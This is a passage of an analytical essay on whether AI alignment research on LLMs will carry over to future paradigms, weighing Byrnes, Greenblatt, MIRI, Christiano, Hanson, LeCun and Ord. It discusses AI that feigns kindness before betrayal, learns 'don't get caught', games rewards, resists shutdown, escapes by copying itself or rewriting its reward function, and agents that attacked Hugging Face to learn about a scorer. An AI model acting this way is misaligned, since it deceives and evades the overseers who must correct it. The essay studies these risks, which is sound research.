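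Byrnes's central prediction still stands because it is about superintelligence, and nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether LLMs can reach that. A lesser prediction looks weaker. He wrote in 2025 that LLMs would remain everyday productivity aids, like search engines or programming tools, and would not become autonomous researchers. LLMs have since found counterexamples to open conjectures, which search engines don't do.

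Byrnes thinks the mathematics is less novel than it looks. In the comments on his post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), a commenter argued that mathematical discoveries often rearrange familiar ideas around a small new one. Byrnes replied that mathematicians had spent two hundred years building up the ideas behind the Langlands program, a set of conjectures that connects number theory with other fields, and that reinforcement learning had not led LLMs to develop anything comparable. By contrast, it had taken AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, past centuries of human knowledge in training runs of up to 72 hours. He added that when mathematicians read an LLM's proof, they can fit it into what they already know, much as a person can learn a stranger's name.

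He still believed that people can figure things out over long periods in a way LLMs never will, but he found it hard to predict from this what LLMs won't do. That makes his claim difficult to refute, so the fact that nobody has refuted it is only weak evidence for it. General AI may still need other methods, but in 2023 people could support that view by pointing to things LLMs plainly couldn't do, and LLMs can now do many of them.

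### Why LLMs mostly behave well

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes explains why today's LLMs are mostly nice and why an agent built by reinforcement learning would not be. This is his best argument, and it would matter even if his forecast were wrong.

The argument starts with pretraining, which turns behavior in the training data directly into behavior of the network. When the next word in a document is "sorry", training makes the network more likely to write "sorry" in that context. Byrnes thinks nothing in the brain works like this. A person listening to speech predicts sounds, but to speak she has to send commands to her mouth, and there is no straightforward way to translate one into the other. People do imitate each other, but because they want to. A person may try skateboarding after seeing someone they admire take it up, but becomes less likely to if they despise the skateboarder.

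An LLM copies people without having a desire to, and it picks up human habits, desires and beliefs along with the behaviour. In most human writing, a person who acts kindly is not preparing to betray anyone. So when an LLM acts kindly, Byrnes thinks an observer can infer that it isn't planning a betrayal, roughly as they could with a person.

RLHF comes next. Byrnes divides the behaviour of a pretrained model into kindness that stays kind, kindness that turns into betrayal when the chance comes, and a remainder that is rude or incoherent. Human raters penalise the remainder, and it shrinks. They can't tell lasting kindness from the treacherous sort, because the two look the same when they rate them. The formula for RLHF in the previous section gives the same result. For two patterns of behaviour $a$ and $b$ with rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$,

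$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r_a - r_b)/\beta}.$$

If lasting kindness and treachery earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio between them stays where pretraining left it. This works out well for an LLM, because human text contains far more examples of lasting kindness than of treachery. The raters could not have created that advantage, because they rewarded both equally.

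An agent that learns only from rewards might watch someone queue and get an ice cream. It would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, which is useful if it already wants ice cream, but watching someone queue would not make it want to queue. Similarly, it could learn from watching people how kindness works and what people gain by it without coming to value kindness. Byrnes thinks people overlook this because most of them have an inborn desire to fit in, and so find it hard to imagine watching others without that desire. An agent without it would be kind only when kindness helped it get rewards.

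### How much of an LLM's ability comes from imitation

Byrnes says that imitation accounts for 99% of why a current LLM does something skilful, and later training accounts for the rest. His partly invented example is a request for a difficult proof. The table gives his guesses for the chance that the model answers correctly after each stage. The other two columns are calculated from those guesses, with each tenfold increase counted as one order of magnitude.

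| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in orders of magnitude | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | $10^{-50}$ | – | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 47 | 95% |
| RLHF or a similar method | 1% | 1 | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 30% | 1.5 | 3% |

Pretraining supplies about 47 of 49.5 orders of magnitude, or 95%, compared with Byrnes's 99%. The gap matters little because the percentage depends mainly on the starting figure, which is the chance that an untrained network produces the answer. A network with random weights picks tokens more or less at random, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer would be $10^{-50}$. For a fifty-token answer, the chance would be $10^{-250}$, and pretraining's share would rise to 99%. The percentage therefore partly reflects the length of the answer, and real proofs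 are longer still. In his 2026 post, Byrnes gave a new invented example with 322 bits of selection from imitation and 10 from reinforcement learning, which puts imitation's share at 97%.

It is also weak evidence about which stage matters most for alignment. The last two stages make the model 300 times as likely to succeed, which turns it from a curiosity into a useful tool. One commenter on the 2026 post argued that pretraining fills a model with facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, while reinforcement learning adjusts its goals and ways of reasoning. Those adjustments might take very little information and still be nearly all that matters for alignment. Choosing between an honest character and an equally common dishonest one, for example, takes only one bit. Byrnes replied that pretraining shapes goals too, because a model that has learned to continue "I'm cold" with a remark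 about putting on a coat will act on that pattern once it has tools. But he called the commenter's overall position very reasonable.

Experiments give better evidence than invented numbers of how much reinforcement learning adds to a model. Byrnes cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that when a model trained with reinforcement learning could solve a problem, the same model without that training usually could too, given up to about a thousand attempts. Another study he cites used interpretability tools and concluded that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use strategies it already has, such as going back a step or questioning an assumption. Byrnes warns that these experiments used older, open models. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, part of an online course, compares an LLM to a cake, with pretraining as the bulk and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top, but allows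 that agents may need more reinforcement learning, at least in computing power.

Liu and colleagues (2025) disagree, and report problems on which the original model failed however often it tried. Byrnes suspects that it failed because these problems had many steps. If a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts, which nobody could run. If the chance per step rises to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model would seem to have a new ability although it had only become more reliable at each step. This explanation is plausible, but Byrnes hasn't shown that it is right, and he says he remains open to Liu and colleagues' claim.

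Even findings about reinforcement learning may not carry over from LLMs to other systems. LLM training is usually described as a sequence of decisions in which the state of the world is just the text the model has written so far. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that this makes the problem so simple that it hardly needs reinforcement learning. An agent acting in a world that it doesn't control would face a much harder problem.

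If Byrnes is right about imitation, the good behaviour of LLMs won't appear by itself in an agent that learns only from rewards. RLHF would then lose most of its value, but other research could still be useful. AI control doesn't rely on the model's niceness, and neither do experiments in which researchers plant a flaw in a model and try to find it. Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, said that interpretability and control could transfer straightforwardly to agents built by reinforcement learning. He said the same of RLHF, but that claim is harder to defend.

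### What an agent built by reinforcement learning would lack

Such an agent gets its desires from its reward function, which programmers write in code. Byrnes expects the agent to pursue something close to what the code rewards, even if the programmers meant something else. Older AI research describes many systems that exploited such gaps. He complains that people now treat this worry as a joke because an LLM asked to help make paperclips gives sensible help. The LLM can do this because it learned from human text what such a request means, and a reward function written in code doesn't provide that understanding.

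RLHF already has a reward model that learns from human judgments, so developers could try using a similar network as the agent's reward function. Byrnes thinks this would fail because the agent would have to optimise so strongly. In RLHF the model starts out capable, needs only light optimisation, and produces harmless nonsense if optimised too much. An agent that starts from nothing needs strong optimisation to learn anything, and a powerful planner that found a flaw in the reward model would produce a competent plan for the wrong goal. Rewards based on observed behaviour also can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught", and Byrnes expects the agent to learn the second.

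He thinks a good reward function is possible. He estimates that the human genome builds compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of readable code. Nobody knows what those lines are, and finding them is a main aim of his research.

An LLM with frozen weights can't permanently correct a mistaken belief the way a person or a scientific field can. An AI that learned continually could, but this would add a further problem. As it built on its own discoveries, it would come to see options that it didn't have when it was tested. It might have good intentions at first and lose them as its understanding of the world changed.

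But continual learning also reduces a problem that LLM researchers worry about a lot, which is how a model will behave in situations its training didn't cover. If the agent keeps learning, its reward function can correct it as soon as it acts. Byrnes sees two exceptions. The correction comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as escaping with a copy of itself or rewriting its own reward function. And the agent may avoid an experience because of how the experience would change it, as people avoid an addictive drug.

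However, developers might never build an agent without imitation. Greenblatt argues that nearly any method allows some imitation, and that developers will mix it in because it gives results sooner. He expects a future system of this kind to include an LLM. Byrnes answers that imitation can interfere with learning. He imagines a woman, Alice, whose brain makes her repeat whatever she hears in the same context. When a friend says something she doesn't understand, she repeats it instead of asking what it means, and so learns less. Greenblatt replies that developers only have to find some use for data from people, and don't have to add it to the brain's algorithm in this crude way.

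Greenblatt's argument is the stronger one as a prediction about most companies. Giving up imitation means giving up abilities that LLMs already have, and a company with customers has little reason to do that. Some developers will do it anyway. David Silver's company has made it a founding principle, so at least one well-funded project intends to build the kind of AI that the premise describes.

### LLMs are moving towards the case Byrnes fears

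Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning on checkable tasks wears away the niceness that LLMs got from human text, because it rewards a model for succeeding by whatever means work, including lying and cheating if the task has a loophole. Developers therefore lose some niceness as they gain competence. They can reduce this loss by fixing faulty tasks, but he doesn't know whether they can eliminate it.

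In his 2026 post he argued that if reinforcement learning still contributes only a small part of what LLMs can do, and already causes obvious problems, then more of it should cause worse ones. He admitted that he couldn't say from first principles how fast the niceness would disappear. He had written in 2025 that if LLMs ever became general AI, they would probably get there by losing the features that make them safe. Their behaviour would depend more on rewards and less on human text, and they would keep learning during use.

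This makes the second premise more worrying, since current successes could fade without any change of method, but it also weakens the third. If LLMs are becoming more like agents built by reinforcement learning, there is no sharp break between the two, and researchers can study part of the feared case now. They could train copies of one model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and measure when each begins to cheat. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to learn about a scorer resemble what Byrnes describes more closely than any chatbot of 2023 does. The obsolescence argument applies more strongly to a team that spent its five years on well-behaved chatbots than to one that studied these agents.

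### Would there be time to adapt?

If there is no time to rerun studies on the new system, only findings that apply to it unchanged will help. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of work and at most two years. He wouldn't rule out a single training run reaching both points within a week.

Byrnes's main reason is again the difference between imitation and learning from scratch. Imitation gives an LLM many human abilities early on, but it becomes less helpful as the model approaches the limits of what people know. A system that learns from scratch has to work out language and science for itself before it can do anything that LLMs can't, and he thinks any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would have stopped it before that point. His example is AlphaZero, for which reaching the level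 of a skilled player took a lot of work and going far beyond it took little more. Researchers who got stuck could also consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works, which would become much more useful once somebody understood the outline.

Byrnes adds that the developers would have little reason to release early versions. Training would be cheap, so they wouldn't need revenue to pay for it, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the system. Alignment researchers outside the project might never get a weak version to test. A group with a clear lead could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

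Greenblatt replies that weaker versions of the new AI will come first and will probably work alongside LLMs. He says a simple core doesn't mean quick progress, because a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet developing them took years of research. He expects the first useful versions to be inefficient and to need enormous computing power. He therefore expects that somebody with a large cluster would train a system able to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

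He also reads the history of Go differently. From the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, he estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power raised the program's skill by 2 to 4 human standard deviations. He puts a skilled player 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it, so crossing that gap would take about 30 to 300 times the computing power. He expects slower progress for AI that matches top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same gap would take nearly 40,000 times the computing power.

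These numbers imply slower progress only if the new method already uses a lot of computing power when it becomes impressive. If it runs on one gaming card, as Byrnes expects, the companies that built data centres for LLMs could supply even the larger increase almost at once. So the disagreement is mostly about how efficient the first impressive version will be. Byrnes added a note in July 2026 arguing that the long run of small improvements to LLMs came largely from their dependence on data and computing power, and wouldn't recur in a brain-like system, but neither of them has evidence from such a system.

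Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate innovations, perhaps twenty. Developers who found a few of them would have a weak general AI and could still need years to find the rest. Someone else compared the brain to a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but a person copying a finished one part by part might see nothing move until the last part was in place.

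Byrnes accepts that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well, but he counts his 0 to 30 person-years only from when it does something impressive that LLMs can't do. The better LLMs get, the later that moment comes, and the longer the new method may go unnoticed while it improves. Counting from that point makes his estimate easier to believe, but it also leaves an earlier period, possibly many years long, in which weak versions exist and a team could practise on them. The team would have to guess which of many obscure projects to follow before any of them produced impressive results. Byrnes wants work on alignment and safe testing to start while the new method still looks irrelevant, and he studies the brain because there is no such system to test.

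## The argument that core problems persist and work can start early

Byrnes can study the brain because he has a particular successor to LLMs in mind. A researcher with no such guess can look for problems that all the candidate designs share. Any capable system that pursues an objective has to get that objective from somewhere, can do more with money and computers, and will eventually do work that its owners can't check. If these facts cause trouble whatever the system's design, researchers can start working on them before they know what the design will be.

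### Problems that don't depend on the design

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about machines that act too fast for people to interrupt. He wrote that anyone who uses one had better be sure the purpose they give it is the purpose they really want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has built much of his later work on this warning. He compares the designers of such machines to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then couldn't eat.

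Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began working on alignment long before LLMs. In a 2017 talk, he used a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The score leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, including the state of the floor. It also gives the broom no reason to stop, because if the broom is 99% sure the cauldron is full, its expected score is 0.99, and one more bucket might raise that to 0.999. The same reasoning applies whether the broom runs on hand-written rules or a neural network.

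Steve Omohundro in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom a few years later, argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and to stay switched on. A toy calculation shows why. Suppose an agent can let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among $k$ others. If nothing in its goal favours one outcome over another, the best of the $k+1$ outcomes is equally likely to be any of them. The agent therefore does better by staying on with probability

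$$\frac{k}{k+1},$$

which is 90% when $k = 9$. More resources open up more outcomes, so they raise $k$.

Supervision causes trouble for a different reason. A supervisor who can check only part of a system's work rewards whatever passes the check. Flawed work that passes as often as sound work earns the same reward, just as Byrnes's raters couldn't tell lasting kindness from treachery. This problem comes from the limits of what the supervisor knows, so replacing the LLM with another kind of AI wouldn't remove it.

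LeCun, who dismisses most fears about AI taking over, provides some evidence that at least the first of these problems would remain in AI that isn't an LLM. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, which he gave while still at Meta, he proposed making AI safe by hard-wiring objectives that it cannot violate. He acknowledged that somebody would have to design those guardrails, which he thinks is easier than people claim because it resembles writing laws. He may be right about the difficulty, but his system would still need a good statement of what people want, even though it isn't an LLM.

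### Why MIRI worked on theory

MIRI called its research on such problems agent foundations. Its researchers studied what it means for a system to have goals, reason about itself and accept correction, and they tried to do so without assuming a particular design. The technical agenda that MIRI published in 2017 describes a system that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects after people tell it to cure cancer. The agenda adds that a system clever enough to work out what people meant might still not do it, just as humans know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraception.

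The problem of shutting a system down is an example of this research. Let $U_c$ be the score an agent expects if it continues and $U_s$ the score it expects if somebody presses its off switch. The agent has a reason to keep people away from the switch if $U_c > U_s$, and a reason to get them to press it if $U_c < U_s$. Its designers could remove both reasons by adding a compensating bonus that makes the two scores equal, but then the agent would also have no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any new program it writes. This argument doesn't depend on what is inside the agent, so researchers could work it out years before anyone had such an agent.

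In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares argues that researchers need a theory of how an AI thinks to know which laboratory tests resemble the situation that matters. Once an AI can do science on its own and could overpower everyone else, it is in a situation that no earlier test fully reproduced. He compares this to making a man called Bob the mock dictator of a town to see whether he would abuse real power over a country. In the town, Bob knows that his neighbours can still stop him. The theory would also have to work the first time. Soares points out that Newton's mechanics passed nearly every test for two centuries but would still misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

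If he is right, successful tests on any kind of AI prove less than they seem to, and a general theory would be very valuable. But Soares doesn't expect one in time. He thinks that most research that helps people aim an AI also helps them make it more capable, and that the gains in capability come first. He no longer thinks it feasible to finish alignment before somebody builds dangerous AI without some unusual theoretical triumph, and he recommends stopping development. Although he is one of the main advocates of theory, he expects part of it to come from work on current systems, and he describes interpretability research on today's networks as a foundation stone for a future science of artificial minds.

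### What the general arguments assume

A problem can carry over to a different kind of AI even if its current solutions don't work there. RLHF is one answer to Wiener's problem of giving a machine the purpose we actually want. An agent that never imitated anyone would have the same problem, but it would show little good behaviour for RLHF to select. Researchers have found similar failures in very different AI systems, which is good evidence that the problems persist but much weaker evidence that the same remedies would work.

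The general statements also contain assumptions about the system. The toy calculation assumes that the agent's goal is equally likely to favour any outcome, which isn't how training produces goals. If a training method made the shutdown outcome nine times as likely to be best as each of the nine alternatives, the agent would have a reason to stay on in only half of cases, since $9/(9+9) = 1/2$. How training shapes goals is part of the method, so even this argument depends partly on the method, though it does show what the developers' training has to overcome.

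The argument about the off switch assumes an agent that maximises an expected score. An LLM that controls a robot and brings someone a drink when asked gives little sign of ranking every possible state of the world. Soares answers that developers want AI to achieve specific results over long periods despite surprises, and that a system that does this reliably will behave as if it cared about the results. On this view, the assumption becomes more accurate as AI gets more capable, whatever its design. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer fit his prediction fairly well, but they don't show that future systems will be close enough to maximising an expected score for the details of the mathematics to apply.

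### The dispute over human values and GPT-4

GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, gave sensible answers to most ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. Some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong about how hard alignment is. MIRI's researchers replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to care about them.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) accepted that MIRI had always said an AI could understand human values without caring about them, but thought MIRI had also made another claim. Let $V$ be a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns how good people would judge it to be. An AI understands human values if it contains something like $V$, and cares about them if it acts to make $V$ high. Barnett was concerned with whether people have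 a version of $V$ they can consult. An AI that understands human values might not give them one, because it might lie or say nothing. He argues that MIRI expected both getting a usable $V$ and making an AI care about it to be hard, and that GPT-4 was well on the way to providing a $V$ about as good as an ordinary person's judgment.

His evidence comes from MIRI's own writing. In an essay by its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a building, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe wish would have to contain all the judgments the wisher would make. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In his talk the next year, he called the flooding broom "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. The broom cares all too much about its objective, and the flood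 happens because Mickey specified that objective badly.

Soares thinks GPT-4's convincing answers to moral questions mostly show that the model can predict what people would say or want to hear, and reveal little about what it would pursue. This is a sound warning to anyone who thinks GPT-4 is aligned, but it doesn't rebut Barnett's claim, because he wasn't arguing that GPT-4 cares about morality.

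Other critics replied, more convincingly, that a more powerful optimiser needs a more exact objective. Suppose a version of $V$ almost always agrees with people, but about one plan in a million is a terrible one that it rates as wonderful. Someone who uses it to compare 100 plans has about a 0.01% chance of coming across such a plan. A planner that searches a billion will find about a thousand of them, and because it picks the plan with the highest score, it may well choose one. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgment, and he correctly says that the old essays didn't demand it. But the planner needs a $V$ without rare, large errors more than it needs a wiser one, and answering ordinary questions well is poor evidence that $V$ has no such errors.

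Barnett's case therefore corrects the history but is only partly reassuring. It also shows that a problem can depend on how AI is built even when it seemed not to. Barnett guesses that MIRI's researchers expected AI to understand ordinary language only just before it became generally intelligent, too late for that ability to help with alignment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT-4's level of language ability so early. The difficulty of stating what people want depends partly on which abilities a method produces first, and LLMs acquire language before almost anything else.

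An agent that learned only from experience, as David Silver proposes, might learn language late. Its developers would then face the problem of teaching it human values in something like the form it had before LLMs, except that they could consult an LLM about human preferences. MIRI's agenda stated the problem broadly enough to apply in either case. It compared human intentions to pictures of cats, which nobody can write rules to recognise but which a system can learn to recognise from examples. Systems still needed to learn values from people after LLMs arrived, but a prediction about which part of the problem would be hardest proved much less accurate.

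### Christiano's case for starting with known methods

In 2016, a year before the first transformer, Paul Christiano argued for concentrating on prosaic AGI despite uncertainty about future AI. He thought there was a more than 10% chance that people would build it. He also thought someone asked in 1990 to name a concrete way to build general AI could easily have given the same group of methods a 10–20% chance.

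He argued that existing proposals for aligning AI depended only weakly on details such as a network's architecture or how it is optimised. Researchers were still looking for any approach that would work for any version of those details, and could worry about the details after finding one. Having the finished AI to study might make them several times more efficient, but it wouldn't give them an answer if they had no idea how to proceed. He also thought the work would be useful even if it failed. If nobody can align prosaic AGI, people would have to agree not to build it, and they need to know that beforehand because they couldn't catch up afterwards.

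Christiano argued that even if new ideas turn out to be necessary, whatever people build will probably use many of the same techniques, so researchers will have to deal with the problems those techniques cause either way. His own forecast provides a modest test of this argument. He thought superhuman prosaic AI would most likely come from reinforcement learning, and he pictured an agent that runs a company for profit, not a system that gets most of its abilities from predicting text. But reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in training LLMs, and it has brought some of the problems he worried about. LeCun's, Silver's and Byrnes's proposals all keep some form of learning or planning towards an objective, so his argument has some force for them too. It is weakest for a system that people mostly write by hand.

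#### How much would it help to know the design?

Christiano also argued that even if each possible design needed a completely different approach to alignment, knowing the design in advance would speed up the work by a factor of at most $1/q$, where $q$ is the probability of the most likely design.

To derive this, let a year of work on the right design be worth 1 and a year on any wrong design be worth 0. A team that knows the design produces 1 unit of value a year. A team that doesn't know can put all its effort into the likeliest design, and it will be right with probability $q$. Its expected output is $q$. Some other plan might do better, but this one is always available, so ignorance never reduces the expected output below $q$. The ratio between the two teams is therefore at most

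$$\frac{1}{q}.$$

If $q = 0.25$, knowing the design makes the work at most four times as valuable. Not knowing it is a substantial loss, but people often choose research topics with worse odds.

The bound describes an average. In three cases out of four, a team that bet on the likeliest design ends up with nothing useful. A team that prepares for every design may need far more than four times the effort. For example, if one design has a probability of 25% and fifteen others have 5% each, preparing fully for all sixteen would take sixteen times as long as preparing for one. The derivation also assumes that success is equally valuable for every design. If a less likely design were much more dangerous, betting on the likeliest one would lose more than the formula suggests.

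The bound fails if the true design isn't on the team's list, because the team can't bet on something it hasn't thought of. The 25% has to be a probability across all possible designs. If it covers only the listed ones, and there is a 60% chance that the true design is missing, the most likely candidate has a probability of $0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.1$, and the bound rises from four to ten. If the true design is certain to be missing, $q = 0$ and there is no bound.

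Christiano could largely set this aside because he defined prosaic AGI as involving no unknown ideas. He thought large architectural choices were the details most likely to matter, and he expected fairly few of them. So his bound supports working on current methods before anyone knows which version will succeed. It can't show that the work would stay useful after a paradigm shift that nobody has described. For that he needs the similarity argument. If work on the wrong design keeps a share $t$ of its value, the team's expected output rises to $q + (1-q)t$. With $q = 0.25$ and $t = 0.4$, that is 0.55, and knowing the design would help by a factor of at most about 1.8.

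### The case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that researchers should mostly wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, he said that people will know more about AI later, and that anyone who saves their resources until then will have more to spend. He gave the example of people in the year 1000 trying to solve social media addiction or the threat of nuclear war. They could have founded a research field, but it would have been useless. He thought a field is worth building only when the time until it is needed roughly matches the time it takes to build.

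Hanson accepts that engineers study failures that have never happened. Before a nuclear plant opens, they ask what would follow if a pipe burst, a strut broke, or both. But they work from the plant's design, and he doubts that anyone can do this usefully for a system they can describe only in the abstract. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he added that knowing in detail how a system works has usually been the key to controlling it. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He would keep a small group asking whether the time for such work has come, and suggested that a dozen people might be enough, or perhaps a hundred.

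His advice depends on progress being gradual. He reckoned that if general AI were to arrive all at once, after an average wait of two centuries, it would have a half-percent chance of arriving in any given year, which would justify starting immediately. He considered a sudden arrival unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements, as with the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives. He also found that even in academic research, the most cited papers account for a small share of all citations.

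In 2019 Hanson was confident that general AI was not close, and he had earlier estimated that it was at least a century away. Both views are much harder to defend now that LLM agents settle open questions in mathematics and break into companies. He also advised working on concrete systems with concrete faults, which now supports research on LLMs and counts against working on the off-switch problem or preparing for a brain-like AI that nobody has built. Someone could therefore accept most of Hanson's reasoning but reject his conclusion about timing and tell the five-year team to continue.

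His point about money also depends on how long one waits. At a real return of 3% a year, savings double in about 23 years but grow by only 16% in five. If general AI might arrive within a decade, investment returns give little reason to delay research, and almost the only reason left to wait is to learn more about the system.

#### LeCun's turbojets

LeCun makes a similar argument using aircraft engines. He told TIME that people can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but that making one reliable took decades of careful engineering. Nobody would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand passengers in it without testing it. In his view, the same kind of work lies ahead for AI, and people can't begin to solve the problem because they don't yet have a good design for a superintelligent system. He used the comparison again in October 2026, when he told an audience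 in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also said that AI can't suddenly become powerful enough to rule people, because it advances gradually in many separate fields.

A commenter on Soares's post told a similar story about the Wright brothers. In the commenter's account, the brothers spent their early years making better gliders and correcting faulty data about lift, and they solved steering quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. People sometimes credit their success instead to working on steering before adding an engine.

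These comparisons support those who expect to learn from small failures. TIME's editors noted that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that led to modern air safety. Aviation could continue after each crash, but there might be no second attempt after an AI escaped human control. LeCun thinks gradual progress rules that out. Soares thinks the decisive test will differ from all earlier ones, however gradual the progress. They disagree about whether failures in weak systems are similar enough to the failures that matter, and the history of turbojets can't settle that question.

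Turbojets are also a less clear example of waiting than LeCun suggests. He mentions thermodynamics as part of what made them safe, but physicists had worked out its basic laws in the nineteenth century, long before anyone built a turbojet. The theory applied to turbojets because it applies to all heat engines. But Sadi Carnot, who began the theory in the 1820s, was trying to understand steam engines, so research on an existing technology led to a theory that also applied to later ones. That gives some support to agent foundations, and at least as much to Soares's hope that interpretability research on current networks could contribute to a general science.

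### Toby Ord on when to do which work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the further off a danger is, the less people know about its form or how to reduce it. He calls this nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find out that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

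Against this he set four reasons to act early:

- **Changing course.** If a field is heading the wrong way, an early correction saves more wasted effort.
- **Lasting improvements.** Someone who trains early can use the skills for longer.
- **Growth.** An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of later work.
- **Serial depth.** Some work has to happen in order, as builders must finish one storey before they start the next.

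Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on the first three and leave most specific research until later decades. He allowed some early research where it would show whether a risk was real or attract academics to the subject. He was working from surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050. The decade he set aside for preparation has passed, so his schedule now allows much more specific research. His general point still applies to the five-year team, because it can move skills and staff, but not a finished sparse autoencoder, to whatever problem turns out to matter.

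He was least sure about serial depth. Business examples suggested to him that a couple of years' head start was usually enough. But serial depth matters a great deal if Byrnes is right that at most two years will separate a new method's first impressive results from superintelligence. If a problem takes five one-year steps, and each needs the result of the one before, hiring more people won't fit the work into two years. The team would have to do at least three of the steps in advance, using only work that doesn't depend on the new system's details. This is probably the strongest reason to do some method-neutral research now, though its strength depends on Byrnes's short timetable, which Greenblatt has given good reasons to doubt.

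### The arithmetic of choice

A team that has to divide its time between LLMs and general theory can put these considerations into a simple formula. Let $p$ be the probability that current methods lead to general AI. Let $t$ be the transfer fraction, the share of a piece of research's value that remains if the method changes, from 0 to 1. Count the value of method-specific work as 1 if current methods succeed. If they don't, it is worth $t$. Its expected value is

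$$p + (1-p)\,t.$$

Suppose method-neutral work is worth $m$ whichever method succeeds. The two are equally good when $p + (1-p)t = m$, which gives

$$t = \frac{m-p}{1-p}.$$

If the transfer fraction is higher than this, the team should prefer method-specific work.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the inputs here are assumptions. With $p = 0.5$ and $m = 0.7$, the break-even point is $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. Someone who thinks current methods have an even chance should still work on LLMs if more than 40% of the value would carry over. Someone who agrees with LeCun would choose a lower $p$, such as 0.1. With $m$ still at 0.7, the break-even point then rises to $0.6/0.9$, or about 0.67. Even LeCun allowed in June 2026 that better language models could be one path, though a slow one, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026).

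The result depends as much on $m$ as on $p$. Hanson would set $m$ low, because he doubts that people can do much for a system they can't describe. With $p = 0.1$ and $m = 0.3$, method-specific work breaks even at a transfer fraction of only 0.22. If $m$ is below $p$, method-specific work is worth more even if none of it carries over. The formula also assumes that method-neutral work is equally useful under current methods and a new one, but the dispute over GPT-4 is a reason to doubt that. If the work is worth 0.7 under current methods but only 0.4 under a new one, the break-even transfer fraction at $p = 0.5$ falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

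The stakes may differ between the two cases as well. Christiano guessed in 2016 that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later, partly because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. If current methods would deliver general AI early and a new method would deliver it late, the team should give the first case more weight. When work matters $w$ times as much under current methods, the formula needs

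$$p' = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

in place of $p$. With $p = 0.1$ and $w = 10$, $p'$ is about 0.53, and for $m = 0.7$ the break-even point falls from 0.67 to 0.37. Someone who gives LLMs only a 10% chance could then have about as much reason to study them as someone who gives them an even chance and ignores the difference in stakes.

Byrnes would instead give more weight to the case of a new method, because he expects it to be harder to align than LLMs and to leave less time. If work matters half as much under current methods as under a new one, then at $p = 0.5$ the adjusted probability is one third, and the break-even point rises from 0.4 to 0.55.

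## What survived earlier changes of method in machine learning

Nobody has measured the transfer fraction of alignment research, but machine learning has changed its methods several times, and there is a good record of what researchers kept using. With hindsight, anyone can pick out something that lasted and claim it was the important part all along, so "survived" needs a fixed meaning before the cases begin. One workable rule is that research survives a change if, five years later, the people building the leading systems still use it for its old purpose. Five years is generous, because on Byrnes's two-year timetable, research that took that long to come back into use would come back too late.

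### Neural networks fell out of favour and came back

To train a neural network, developers need to know how a small change to any weight would affect the final error. Backpropagation works this out from the output backwards. If layer $l$ turns activity $h_{l-1}$ into $h_l$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{\partial h_l}{\partial h_{l-1}}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_l},$$

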